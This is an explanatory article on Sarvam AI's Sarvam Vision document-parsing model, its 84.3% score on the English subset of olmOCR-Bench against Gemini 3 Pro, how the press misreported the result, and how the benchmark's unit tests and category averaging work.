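# Sarvam Vision's 84.3% on the English Part of olmOCR-Bench, Ahead of Gemini 3 Pro

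## What did Sarvam AI report in February 2026?

Sarvam Vision is an AI model that turns images of pages into text. Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, released it on 5 February 2026 and reported that it scored 84.3% on the English documents in olmOCR-Bench, a test from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a far more general model, scored 80.2% on the same documents.

The figures come from Sarvam AI's launch post, *Sarvam Vision*. Sarvam used only English pages, 1,258 of the benchmark's 1,403, and listed each model's pass rate in eight categories of test. Those rates average 84.34% for Sarvam Vision and 80.15% for Gemini 3 Pro. They measure the share of checks passed, such as whether a given sentence appears in the output, rather than the share of words read correctly.

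Pratyush Kumar, one of Sarvam's two founders, also announced the result on X. The news agency IANS, in *India's Sarvam AI outperforms global peers in OCR, speech models*, quoted him as reporting "84.3 per cent on the olmOCR-Bench (English only subset)", ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek OCR 2, a document reader from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many people who repeated the number left out "English only subset".

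### From a scan to usable text

To a computer, a scanned page is a grid of coloured dots. Nobody can search it for a name or copy a figure out of it until a program has worked out which letters the dots form. This is called optical character recognition (OCR), and it is about all a page of a novel needs. But if a program reads straight across a page with two columns, every word may be right and no sentence will make sense. A table is also useless if its numbers come out as one long line. Document parsing is OCR that also recovers the structure of a page: its reading order, tables, formulas and headings. olmOCR-Bench tests document parsing, although most of the press called it an OCR test.

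Offices need software that can read difficult documents. Arora's *Why an Indian Startup's AI Performed Better Than Gemini & OpenAI* gives the examples of an English bank form with some of the answers in Hindi and a bill photocopied twice. Staff in Indian banks, clinics and courts still read such papers by eye and correct the errors by hand. Archives have the same problem on a larger scale. Much of India's knowledge about itself is in physical documents and old scans that historians cannot search, which Sarvam AI calls "knowledge locked in plain sight". AI developers also want this text because language models learn from text, and a good deal of it is in PDFs and scanned books.

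Sarvam Vision and Gemini 3 Pro are both vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text. A user can give either one a scanned page to transcribe or a photograph to describe. Sarvam's launch post includes a street scene with a caption in Kannada, and an airport arrivals board that Sarvam Vision turned into a table.

Sarvam Vision is probably much smaller than Gemini 3 Pro. It has 3 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. In *Has Sarvam AI beaten ChatGPT and Google Gemini?* (2026), News Arena repeated a rumour that Gemini 3 has nearly 2 trillion, which would make it more than 600 times as large.

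Sarvam Vision is also more specialised than Gemini 3 Pro. It can caption a photograph, but Sarvam has focused on document parsing. Gemini 3 Pro was Google's leading general-purpose model at the time, built to write code, work through mathematics and hold a conversation as well as read documents. A small model that concentrates on one job can do it very well, and two other specialised document readers in Sarvam's table also scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro, so Sarvam Vision's result is good but less surprising than the parameter counts suggest.

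### The company and the IndiaAI Mission

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam AI in August 2023. In April 2025 the Indian government chose the company to build a "sovereign" large language model, according to Sarvam AI's *The government of India selects Sarvam* (2025). The IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for developing AI, provides the money and computing power. Sarvam's proposal was one of 67, according to IANS's *India’s sovereign AI model strategy delivering results*. The government later widened the programme, and Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a government press note, lists Sarvam as one of 12 organisations in it. The note puts the support at ₹246.72 crore, or about 2.5 billion rupees.

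Sarvam presents Sarvam Vision as part of its "sovereign model series" and says it built the model from its own 3-billion-parameter base model. "Sovereign" in this context usually means that a country builds and runs its AI domestically, on infrastructure it controls.

Sarvam had built some of its earlier models on other companies' work. Its translation model for the 22 official Indian languages started from Gemma 3, an open model from Google, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*. Sarvam-M, a language model released in May 2025, started from a model by the French company Mistral. Sarvam trained it further for Indian languages, which left it about 1% less accurate than the original on English and general-knowledge questions, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model*. Less than a year later, Sarvam reported a lead on English documents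 with a model that it described as built entirely in-house.

The timing helped spread the news. The India AI Impact Summit, a large international meeting in New Delhi, opened on 16 February, eleven days after the launch, and ran until the 20th. Sarvam presented two general language models there, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. In its coverage of those models, South First (2026) repeated Kumar's sentence about olmOCR-Bench and kept the phrase "English only subset".

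### How the claim changed in retelling

Kumar's claim had three limits: one model, one benchmark, and only the English documents in that benchmark. All three came loose within days.

News reports left out the limit to English more often than any other qualification. On the evening of the launch, Business Today's *Sarvam AI unveils 'Sarvam Vision', a multilingual document intelligence model* (2026) reported that the model surpassed Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in "document intelligence". It gave no score, and it mentioned tests in 22 Indian languages but none on English documents. NDTV's *All About Sarvam AI, India's "Sovereign" AI* and The Pioneer's *India’s Sarvam AI beats Google Gemini and ChatGPT* both gave the 84.3%, but as a score on the whole of olmOCR-Bench. The omission is small in itself, since Sarvam's filter kept about nine in ten of the benchmark's pages. It did more harm by misleading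 readers about the language of the documents. Sarvam is well known for its work on Indian languages, so readers could assume the score was for documents in those languages, and none of these reports told them otherwise.

Some outlets reported the wrong language for the result. The clearest example is *India's Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, on a website of the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI). According to this article, Sarvam Vision scored higher than the Google and OpenAI models on olmOCR-Bench "particularly in recognizing complex Indian scripts and documents". The English split contains no such documents, because Sarvam had removed every page that was not in English. An IANS report included both versions. Its opening sentence is about benchmarks "for Indian languages", and the next paragraph quotes Kumar on the English subset.

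Even careful writers made this mistake when explaining the score. The Hans India's *Sarvam AI Challenges Global Giants, But Only in Select Areas* is sceptical about the larger claims, yet it attributes Sarvam's edge to fine-tuning on Indic scripts. Arora warns that real documents vary far more than test pages, but attributes the high scores to training on Indian documents that mix several scripts on a page. Practice on faded Indian scans might conceivably help a model read faded English ones, but familiarity with Tamil or Bengali letters cannot explain a lead on pages that have none.

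The confusion arose because Sarvam's launch post also reported results for 22 Indian languages, from a separate benchmark that the company had built itself, and the model led Gemini 3 Pro there too. Reporters mistakenly presented the English score as a result for Indian languages. Two days after the launch, Business Today (2026) distinguished the two results in a single sentence: 84.3% on English documents, and an average word accuracy of 87.36% across the 22 Indian languages. The distinction matters to anyone with a use for the model. For example, a state archive that wants to digitise Tamil land records can't tell from the 84.3% how well the model would read them.

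Some outlets copied so carelessly that they confused Sarvam Vision with Bulbul V3, a text-to-speech model Sarvam had also just released. IANS reported that Bulbul could "handle different quality scans and content", and NDTV said its sample set ran from 1800 to the present. The wording in both reports closely matches Sarvam's description of the page images in its Indian-language benchmark.

Coverage also changed which systems Sarvam Vision had beaten, and "Beats Google Gemini and ChatGPT" became the standard headline. *Proud Moment For India* (Kanchwala, 2026) extended the win to "Language Processing". Sarvam's table has no entry for ChatGPT, which is an application for the public. It lists GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's models, whose eight pass rates average 69.8%. That is well below Sarvam Vision's 84.3%, but the benchmark tests document parsing and doesn't measure how the models compare at conversation,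 programming or anything else that most people use ChatGPT and Gemini for.

Sarvam's own claims about general ability have been much more modest than those headlines. When the company upgraded its 105-billion-parameter language model in November 2026, it compared the new version with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a model from Google's light and cheap range (Faisal, 2026, *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model*). Kumar called the upgraded model "one of the best Flash-Lite class models, open or closed".

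### What Indians took the result to show

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, treated the release as a success for government policy. "Our sovereign model strategy is delivering results," he wrote on X on 8 February, in a post that Boldsky's *Sarvam AI Beats Gemini, ChatGPT in Indian Language OCR and Speech Tasks* reproduces. He added that "even the most critical reviewers" were praising the model. Open Source For You's *India’s Sarvam AI Challenges Big Tech With 84.3% OCR Accuracy* took the score as placing India in a small group of countries, with the United States and China, that have developed their own foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. A document-parsing score does little to support that conclusion, and the two language models from the summit are better evidence for it.

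Vaishnaw may have been thinking of Deedy Das, a partner at the American venture capital firm Menlo Ventures and the best-known critic of Sarvam-M in 2025. Das noted that the model had only 23 downloads in two days, while a speech model by two Korean students had about 200,000 in a month, and he called the contrast "embarrassing". In February 2026 he wrote "I was wrong about Sarvam" in a post quoted by NDTV.

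Das, though, was praising Sarvam's speech and OCR models for Indian languages. He thought the company was filling a gap that the big laboratories would probably not give their full attention, at least in the short term. This is an argument for specialising where the competition is weak, and the English result has little to do with it. The big laboratories have worked hardest on English documents, and Sarvam AI itself concedes that frontier models have "established a high bar" there. If the 84.3% supports any claim about home-grown models, it is the less expected one that an Indian team can also compete with the big laboratories on English documents, in one narrow task. Hardly anyone in the Indian press made that argument, perhaps because so few reports mentioned that the pages were in English.

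The sceptics mostly accepted the score but disputed how broadly it applied. News Arena answered its own headline's question with "both yes and no", meaning yes on the benchmarks and no on reasoning, coding, tutoring and the other everyday uses of ChatGPT and Gemini. That is fair for Sarvam Vision, but News Arena applied it to Sarvam's models in general, which was soon out of date because the company presented its two general language models at the summit the following week. Like The Hans India, it concluded that India is short of computing power, not talent. The result fits that conclusion but is not much of a test of it, because such a shortage matters least for projects like a small document reader.

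TechRadar's *This Indian AI startup is claiming victory over Gemini and ChatGPT* cautioned that benchmarks are snapshots and that adoption would be the proof. Some adoption has followed. By August 2026, Sarvam's document systems had digitised more than 35 million pages and investors valued the company at $1.51 billion, according to Dhruvaraj (2026) in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*. The same article shows how far Sarvam remained behind in India's consumer market, where ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in May and Gemini had 229 million.

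The argument over home-grown AI resumed in November, this time with criticism of Sarvam. On the 16th, the company opened Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for paying customers on computers in India. Six of its eight models were Chinese and one was Sarvam's own. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) defends the decision as a way to earn money while the slower research continues, but concedes to critics that public funds were in effect subsidising hardware that mainly runs Chinese models. A day after the launch, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported a warning from Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other founder, against dependence on foreign AI.

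## How does olmOCR-Bench mark a page?

olmOCR-Bench marks a page by running a few short checks, called unit tests, on the text that a model produces from it. Each test passes or fails. One might look for a number in the right column of a table. A program runs all the tests, and it doesn't need a complete correct transcription of the page.

The Allen Institute for AI released the benchmark in 2025 to measure olmOCR, its own document reader. The institute builds language models and wanted to train them on the text in PDFs. Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini (2026) report in *The OLMOCR Project* that they ran olmOCR on more than 100 million PDFs to collect training text for Olmo 3, one of the institute's models. A model loses marks on the benchmark for copying page numbers because a number that interrupts a sentence is a nuisance in training text, even though people can ignore it. The team also added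 tests as it found new kinds of failure, and used the results to decide what to fix in olmOCR next.

### Where the pages and tests come from

The benchmark has 1,403 pages in seven groups, each a type of page that document readers often get wrong. The counts below are from the Allen Institute for AI's dataset description, *olmOCR-bench*.

| Category | Pages | Tests | Source of the pages | What the tests check |
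|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv maths | 522 | 2,927 | arXiv, an online archive of research papers | Formulas |
| Headers and footers | 266 | 753 | The institute's own PDF collection | Text that should be absent |
| Multi-column | 231 | 884 | The institute's own PDF collection | Reading order |
| Tables | 188 | 1,020 | The institute's own PDF collection | Table cells |
| Old scans | 98 | 526 | Library of Congress | Text present (279), reading order (177), text absent (70) |
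| Long tiny text | 62 | 442 | Internet Archive | Text present |
| Old scans with maths | 36 | 458 | Internet Archive | Formulas |
| Total | 1,403 | 7,010 | | |

The released files contain 7,019 tests, nine more than the stated 7,010. Seven of the extra tests are for headers and footers and two for tables.

AI models drafted many of the tests, and people then checked them. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's older and cheaper models, wrote tests about cells in sample tables. For headers and footers, a layout-detection program located the parts of the page outside the main content, and Gemini 2.0 Flash transcribed them. For multi-column pages, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 rebuilt each page in HTML, the code behind web pages, which gave the team passages of text in their proper order. A model also picked out the passages for long tiny text, a category of densely printed pages from books such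 as dictionaries. The dataset's description names that model as Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the 2026 paper names OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The other categories relied less on AI. Researchers who post a paper on arXiv often supply its LaTeX, the text notation for mathematical formulas, so the team could match the formulas on a page with the original code. People transcribed the equations in the old textbooks manually. The Library of Congress already had human transcriptions of its historical letters and typewritten documents.

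Using a Google model to draft tests could bias the results. According to LlamaIndex's *OlmOCR-Bench Review*, the institute included only tables that Gemini Flash could parse consistently. LlamaIndex sells document-parsing software, so it has an interest in how people measure such products, but the concern is reasonable. If this choice helped either model, it probably helped Gemini 3 Pro, so it is unlikely to explain why Sarvam Vision scored higher.

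*Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) reports that the manual checking took hours. Reviewers labelled tests "verified" or "rejected". The dataset's change log entry *Removing rejected tests* records the deletion of seven tests, four from multi-column pages and three from old scans with maths. One of the seven used a sentence about the mineral zircon that was full of ion charges such as Er³⁺. A reviewer probably rejected it because the team tries to keep superscripts out of its multi-column tests.

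Most of the pages are academic or historical. LlamaIndex objects that the benchmark neglects invoices, forms and financial statements, which make up much of what offices need to read. The criticism is fair if someone treats the score as a measure of office work, but the institute chose its pages with training text in mind.

### What each kind of test checks

The simplest tests are for the presence of text. The program searches the output for a passage, usually one to three sentences long, and the test passes if the passage is there with matching capital letters. All 721 of these tests use pages of tiny print or old scans, where the main difficulty is recognising the letters.

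Tests for the absence of text pass if the output leaves out something that a clean transcription shouldn't contain, such as a running header or a page number. They ignore capitalization, and some check only the beginning or end of the output. For example, a test might require that "5" not appear in the last 20 characters, because a 5 elsewhere could belong to the text. A model that returned nothing would pass all 753 absence tests in the headers and footers category, so a high score there means little unless the model also does well in the other categories.

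A reading-order test checks that one passage comes before another. For example, on one page of a paper about speech processing, the heading "Abstract" must come before a sentence that mentions the conclusion in Section 5. The program has to find both passages before it can compare their positions. A model that reads straight across two columns will usually fail because it splits up the sentences, so the program can't find them.

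Table tests look for a cell with a particular value and check what is next to it or which heading it is under. Poznanski and colleagues give the example of a results table in which the cell "0.4" must be to the right of "moOCR", a made-up model. The model being tested can write the table in HTML or in Markdown, a simpler notation, but tables with merged cells generally need HTML.

Almost half of the tests, 3,385 of 7,010, are on formulas. The model has to write each formula in LaTeX. The program then draws it with KaTeX, software that displays LaTeX on web pages, and compares the positions of the symbols with those in the correct version. For example, if an integral sign should be to the left of an *x*, it has to be there in the drawing. Different LaTeX code for the same formula passes if it looks the same when drawn.

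Finally, a baseline check looks for serious failures that language models sometimes produce, such as repeating a phrase over and over or inserting characters from a language that isn't on the page. The 7,010 tests in the table don't include this check, but it counts as an eighth category in the score.

### How exact a match must be

The text tests use fuzzy matching, which accepts small differences from the expected text. This keeps a model from failing a test on a long passage because of one misread comma. Each test limits how many characters can be added, deleted or replaced. Fuzzy matching makes absence tests stricter, because a slightly misspelled copy of a header still counts as a copy.

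The limits are small and don't depend much on the length of the passage. They range from one change to four among the reading-order tests that *Removing rejected tests* lists and keeps. One test allows a single change in a passage of more than 170 characters about heart patients. Another allows four in "Microbeam Analysis, 239-246.", which is 28 characters long, so a model could get most of the digits in its page numbers wrong and still pass.

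Fuzzy matching can let serious errors pass. One test uses a sentence from the instructions for an American tax form that ends in "$1,500", and allows four changes. A model that wrote "$7,600" instead would pass, because it would have made only two. Formulas get less leeway, and those in the same change log entry allow no changes.

### Why the tests are pass or fail

Many other OCR benchmarks use edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn a model's output into a reference transcription. Fuzzy matching applies the same idea to one passage, but a benchmark based on edit distance usually compares everything on the page and gives partial credit for close output. Poznanski and colleagues had two objections to such benchmarks.

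One objection to edit distance is that a page can have more than one correct transcription. Suppose a figure's caption sits beside a passage of text. A transcription can reasonably put the caption before or after the passage. But if the reference puts it before, a model that puts it after gets a large edit distance, because the whole caption is in a different place from the reference. A model that puts the caption in the middle of the passage may get a smaller edit distance, even though it interrupts the text. A unit test can require the two halves of the passage to appear in order with no caption between them, and accept the caption on either side.

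But the tests in the change log are weaker than this example. They check only that one passage comes before another, so they would miss a caption that landed between the two. They do catch swapped columns, which is the more damaging mistake.

The other objection is that edit distance poorly reflects how serious an error is. Poznanski and colleagues compare two transcriptions of a table with the headings "Model", "Size (if known)" and "Score", and a single row for moOCR with the size left blank and a score of 0.4. Model A got everything right, but its HTML bolded each heading separately while the reference bolded the whole row, and its edit distance was 32.08. Model B put the 0.4 in the size column, which makes the table wrong, but its edit distance was only 3.70. Model A passed the unit test and Model B failed it.

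The formula example has the same pattern. Model A's LaTeX was quite different from the reference, with an edit distance of 37.84, but it produced the same formula and passed. Model B's LaTeX was much closer, at 9.33, but it failed because it marked one *x* as ordinary text, so the letter came out upright instead of in the italics used for mathematical variables. This example is less convincing than the table, because most readers would still understand Model B's formula. It does show that the formula tests can be strict about appearance.

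I think there are strong reasons to use unit tests for tables and formulas, because a small change in the code can ruin the result and a large one can be harmless.

Each page has only a few tests, which cover a small part of it. The tables category has between five and six tests per page, so a model can get many cells wrong without failing a test. LlamaIndex calls the tests "quite coarse" for this kind of content. This matters more for a single page's score than for an average over hundreds of pages.

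### An invented page with five tests

In this hypothetical example, a page from a 1931 engineering journal has two columns, a running header, a small table and one formula. The page has five tests, and a model produces the output described here.

| Test | On the page | In the model's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text present, up to two changes allowed | "The cable failed at 412 tonnes." | "The cable failed at 417 tonnes." | Pass |
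| Text absent | The header "Bridge Review, May 1931" | No header | Pass |
| Reading order | The end of the left column comes before the start of the right | Same order | Pass |
| Table cell | "18" is under "Sag (mm)" | "18" is under "Load (t)" | Fail |
| Formula | *d* = *WL*³/48*EI* | *d* = *WL*²/48*EI* | Fail |

The model passes three of the five tests, or 60%, though nearly every word on the page could be correct. It passes the first test with the wrong number because 417 is only one character away from 412.

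Real pages seldom have such a mixture, since old scans are the only category in the table above with more than one kind of test. The benchmark pools all the tests in a category instead of averaging the pass rates of individual pages, so a page with ten tests counts twice as much as a page with five in the same category.

### How the tests become one score

The total is the plain average of the eight category pass rates:

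$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{c=1}^{8}\frac{\text{tests passed in category } c}{\text{tests in category } c}$$

Each category therefore contributes at most 12.5 points, however many tests it has. The arXiv maths category has 2,927 tests, about 42% of the total, so each is worth about 0.004 points. Long tiny text has 442 tests, so each is worth about 0.028 points, more than six times as much.

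The imbalance is greater between pages. The old scans with maths category has only 36 pages, so each is worth about 0.35 points on average, compared with 0.024 for a page of arXiv maths. Unusually good or bad results on a handful of old textbook pages can therefore change a model's total noticeably. Sarvam Vision's lead of 4.2 points over Gemini 3 Pro is equivalent to passing about 150 more tests in old scans with maths, or about 980 more in arXiv maths.

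Good models get similar scores in the baseline category. The Allen Institute for AI published results for 12 set-ups of various models, and 11 scored at least 94% in this category, while Qwen 2 VL, an older model, scored 55.5%. Almost every model thus gets about 12 points for avoiding gibberish, which makes the differences between totals smaller than they would be if the average covered only the other seven categories.

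A plain average of categories is sensible, because otherwise the formulas would dominate the score. EvalScope, a general testing toolkit, scores its version of the benchmark differently. According to its guide, *olmOCR-Bench*, the headline score averages over pages and leaves out both maths categories. That score is therefore not comparable with Sarvam's 84.3%.

### Which pages Sarvam kept

Sarvam AI kept 1,258 of the 1,403 pages and removed 145, which reduced the number of tests from 7,019 to 6,483. It wrote that it had "filtered out 1,258 samples out of 1,403 total samples", which literally means that it removed the 1,258, but its description of the filtered dataset, *olmOCR-bench (English Only)*, confirms that it kept them.

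Of the 145 pages that Sarvam removed, 76 were from headers and footers, 49 from multi-column pages, 19 from tables and one from arXiv maths. The other three categories lost no pages. The headers and footers category changed most, losing 240 of its 760 tests, nearly a third.

The benchmark had many pages in other languages, although the Allen Institute describes it as an English-language benchmark and LlamaIndex states that the institute excluded text in other languages. For example, one page in the headers and footers category is an official notice in Spanish, and one multi-column page is from a French local government magazine. All but one of the pages that Sarvam removed were in the three categories that use the institute's own PDF collection. The institute gathered that collection from public websites and evidently did not remove all the foreign-language pages.

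Removing the non-English pages probably helped Sarvam Vision a little. Sarvam trained the model on English and Indian languages, so it may well read Spanish and French less accurately than Gemini 3 Pro does. The effect on the total is small because the filter barely changed most categories. If a model's pass rate were 10 points lower on the removed tests than on the kept ones in each of the three main categories affected, filtering would raise its total by about 0.8 points. Sarvam Vision would have to do about 54 points worse on the foreign pages than on the English ones for the filter to explain its whole 4.2-point lead, even if Gemini 3 Pro did equally well on both.

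## How does Sarvam Vision read a page?

Sarvam Vision's document system has three parts. A semantic layout parser finds the blocks on a page and labels them as paragraphs, tables, headers and so on. A reading order network puts the blocks in the order a person would read them. The 3-billion-parameter vision-language model writes out what each block contains. Sarvam AI describes the parser and the network as "harness modules" that work with the model, so the 84.3% probably reflects all three parts and not the model alone.

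The company has published little more than the names of these parts. It hasn't given the order in which they run, the size of the two modules, or the resolution of the page images. It also hasn't described the vision encoder, the component that converts an image into numbers the model can process.

Sarvam Vision very likely reads a page one block at a time. Sarvam AI's comments in the code it provides for developers list a separate prompt for each kind of content, which would make little sense if the model read a whole page at once. Ordinary transcription is the default for "all text blocks", while other prompts can turn a table into HTML or Markdown, turn a chart into a table of its data, or caption a picture. The code belongs to an older service that Sarvam has since replaced, but the newer one can also return a page as blocks, each with its text, a tag and its position, according to Sarvam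 AI's *Document Intelligence Overview*.

The chart prompt goes beyond ordinary OCR, which would return only the words and numbers printed on a chart. In one of Sarvam's examples, a page from a machine-learning paper, the model turned a chart into a table of estimated values, such as 0.195.

### How a similar system passes a page along

IndicOCR is a different system, and its design is not evidence of how Sarvam's works inside. But its developers have published the details that Sarvam has not, so it is a useful illustration of a pipeline that begins with layout. Two Indian groups released it for English and the same 22 Indian languages, as Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat's *IndicOCR* (2026) explains. It handles a page in four steps:

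1. A layout model with 33 million parameters draws a box around each block, gives the block one of 37 labels, such as "Paragraph" or "Footnote", and ranks the blocks in reading order.
2. The layout model writes the boxes, labels and ranks to a file in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The file contains none of the page's text yet.
3. A text recogniser with 0.8 billion parameters transcribes the blocks that contain text. It writes formulas in LaTeX and tables in HTML or Markdown.
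4. The program joins the transcriptions in order to make one Markdown document.

The sample output for a page of mathematics begins with these three blocks:

| Order | Label | Layout model's confidence | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Header | 0.60 | (empty) |
| 1 | Page number | 0.75 | 229 |
| 2 | Paragraph | 0.86 | "Thus we see that, if we can prove that twice…" |

The header has no text because IndicOCR doesn't send running headers and footers to the recogniser unless the user changes the settings. olmOCR-Bench rewards leaving out such text, and a layout parser makes this easy. But IndicOCR does transcribe page numbers, and would lose marks for any it left in the final text.

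Dividing the work this way lets each model be small, and developers can replace one without retraining the other. But the recogniser can't correct layout mistakes. If the layout model misses a paragraph or labels it as a header, the paragraph disappears from the output. Correctly read text can also come out in the wrong order, and IndicOCR's developers list complex multi-column pages as a remaining weakness. A general-purpose model that takes in the whole page avoids these particular errors, but it has to find, order and read the blocks all at once.

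### What a state-space model is

Sarvam AI calls Sarvam Vision a state-space model, whereas most well-known language models are transformers. Both kinds write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but they keep track of earlier tokens differently.

A state-space model keeps a running summary, called the state, and updates it at every token. The basic calculation is:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

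Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output, and each is a list of numbers. The matrix $A$ determines how much of the old state carries over, $B$ how the new input changes the state, and $C$ how the state produces the output.

Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are single numbers, with $A$ = 0.9 and $B$ = $C$ = 1. If the first input is 10 and all the later ones are 0, the state goes from 10 to 9 to 8.1, and 50 steps after the first input it is about 0.05, so almost nothing of that input is left. In a real model, the state contains many numbers that fade at different rates. In newer designs, such as Mamba, the current token can also change how the state is updated, so the model can keep important information for longer. Sarvam hasn't said which design it uses.

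A transformer uses attention, which means it stores a record of every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them. These records don't fade, but their number grows with each new token.

| After *n* tokens | Transformer's attention | State-space model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for earlier tokens | Grows in proportion to *n* | Fixed |
| Time to use them for the next token | Grows in proportion to *n* | Fixed |
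| Total time for all *n* tokens | Grows in proportion to *n*² | Grows in proportion to *n* |

A hypothetical transformer of about 3 billion parameters, with 28 layers that each store 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, would need about 115 kilobytes of memory per token to store these numbers, or 1.15 gigabytes for a 10,000-token page. A server reading 50 such pages at once would need 57 gigabytes just to store these numbers. A state-space model of similar size might have a state of about 84 megabytes, whether it has processed 100 tokens or 10,000, so 50 pages would need only about 4 gigabytes. The transformer would use less memory for pages of fewer than about 730 tokens.

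The design therefore suits long pages. Writing out a dictionary page or a large financial table can take thousands of tokens, in addition to those used by the page image.

A fixed-size state can't hold every detail, which is a problem for transcription because it requires exact copying. A transformer can look back at the part of the image that shows a particular digit, but a pure state-space model can copy the digit only if its state still contains it. Many recent state-space models include a few attention layers for this reason. Sarvam hasn't said whether its model does.

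Reading a page in blocks reduces this problem, because the model has to retain only one paragraph or table at a time. It also makes the state-space design less valuable, because a transformer also needs little compute to read an ordinary paragraph of a few hundred tokens. If Sarvam Vision does work block by block, the savings come mainly from big tables and dense columns. Sarvam calls the model "inference-efficient", meaning it takes little compute to run, but its launch post gives no speed or memory figures to compare with a transformer's.

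### How Sarvam trained it

Sarvam AI attributes its main advances to data and training algorithms. It further trained its own base model in three stages.

The first was continued pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token on a very large collection of data. Training it further on new material, such as page images and their text, extends what it can do without retraining it from scratch.

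The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of a specific task with correct answers. For document parsing, an example might be an image of a table and the HTML that reproduces it.

The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task, a program checks and scores the result, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In one common version, the model attempts the same page several times, and training compares each score with the average. Suppose four transcriptions of a page pass 3, 5, 5 and 7 of ten checks. The average is 5, so training makes the transcription that passed 7 more likely and the one that passed 3 less likely, and leaves the other two about as they were.

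The last stage can correct errors that fine-tuning barely penalizes. Fine-tuning usually trains a model to match the reference answer token by token, so, as with edit distance, a number in the wrong column of a table hardly counts. In the last stage, a program can check that number directly and give no reward if it is misplaced.

Sarvam hasn't published what its rewards measure. The Allen Institute used unit tests as rewards when it trained a version of olmOCR, and Sarvam may have done something similar. If so, it trained Sarvam Vision to pass the kind of test that olmOCR-Bench uses. That would be a legitimate way to train a document reader, but it could make the model's lead larger on this benchmark than on others.

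The training data combined synthetic and real pages in English and all 22 Indian languages. The pages came from scientific literature, financial documents, government bulletins, historical manuscripts, textbooks, magazines and newspapers. Sarvam also built separate datasets for particular skills. The table datasets focused on how cells relate to one another, and the chart datasets paired each chart with text for tasks such as extracting the data or describing the trend.

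Synthetic pages are useful because the program that creates each page already has its text, so no one has to transcribe it. They are especially helpful for languages with few transcribed scans. However, they tend to be cleaner than real documents, so a model also needs training on faded ink and crooked scans. Sarvam hasn't said how many pages it used or how many were synthetic.

### The failures that Sarvam showed

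The launch post includes two failures, both on photographs. One photograph shows a shop in Kolkata with a Bengali sign. The model gave the name as "Doyamondilibrerii" and translated it as "Doyamond Library". The sign probably says "Diamond Library", with the English words spelled in Bengali letters. If so, the model read the letters approximately right but didn't recognise the word "diamond". The rest of its description was more useful, with a full street address and a guess that the shop was a bookstore or library.

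In the other failure, Sarvam asked the model to describe a street scene in Santali, a language with relatively little digital text to train on, and the model answered in English. The description was also rather vague, mentioning "various shops and buildings" and a blue sky. Sarvam warns that the model may follow such uncommon requests poorly.

Neither example shows much about how well the model transcribes documents. Some of the examples Sarvam presents as successes are more informative, because they contain small flaws. In the text from the machine-learning paper, the model kept the hyphens that split words at the ends of lines, so "injection" came out as "in- jection" and a search for the whole word would miss it. In a Hindi religious story, a short reply appears twice in a row, the first time without the speaker's name. The model probably repeated it by mistake.

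### What users get

People use Sarvam Vision mainly through Document AI, an online service for developers. It accepts PDFs, PNG and JPG images, and ZIP files of page images, in English and the 22 official Indian languages. It outputs HTML, Markdown or JSON. Sarvam also has a workspace for people who don't write code, which can produce Word files and plain text, according to Sarvam AI's *FAQs*.

Sarvam AI's *Document AI API overview* describes the service's four operations. Parse transcribes a whole document, and Extract returns only the fields the user asks for, such as an invoice number. Split separates a bundle of scanned papers into individual documents, and Classify sorts documents by type. In October, Sarvam AI advised users to set the language for English pages because the service otherwise assumed an Indian language. Tests on English documents that leave that setting unchanged may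 produce worse results than the model is capable of.

Long documents must be split before processing. In October, the limit was ten pages per job. Sarvam AI now sets a separate limit for each operation, and the rate limits in its *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits* assume 20 pages per Parse request.

As of November, transcription cost ₹0.50 per page before tax, or about half a US cent, and extraction cost ₹1.00. A state archive could transcribe a million pages for ₹500,000. New users get ₹100 of free credit, enough to transcribe 200 pages. The service was free in February, and the price was ₹1.50 per page before Sarvam cut it by two-thirds. Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Slashes Vision API Pricing by 67%* reports that the company attributed the cut to more efficient infrastructure, parts of which it had redesigned as use grew. The lower price is therefore only weak evidence that the state-space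 design itself saves money.

Customers can also run the model through their own Amazon Web Services accounts. On Amazon's marketplace, Sarvam AI charges $5 an hour for processing documents in batches and $10 an hour for immediate results on the machines it recommends. Amazon may also charge for the computing. This could suit an organisation with a large, steady volume of documents.

Sarvam doesn't offer Sarvam Vision's weights, the trained values of its parameters, for download on the company's model page, so outside researchers can't check how much of the system's accuracy comes from the model and how much from the layout parser. By contrast, Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter language model is open-weight, as Faisal notes.

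The February test is also hard to repeat on the same model. By October the service ran Sarvam Vision 1.5, which Sarvam had trained to extract fields as well as transcribe pages. Anyone who submits the benchmark's pages today is therefore probably testing a later model than the one that scored 84.3%. The model may soon change again, since Sarvam said in late November that it would release more vision models within two weeks.

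## Where does the lead over Gemini 3 Pro come from?

Most of Sarvam Vision's lead comes from two of the eight categories. It scored 15.9 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on formulas in arXiv papers and 12.3 points higher on leaving out headers and footers. In the other six categories the two models were nearly level.

The pass rates below are from Sarvam AI's launch post. The last column gives each difference as an approximate number of tests, using the counts in *olmOCR-bench (English Only)*.

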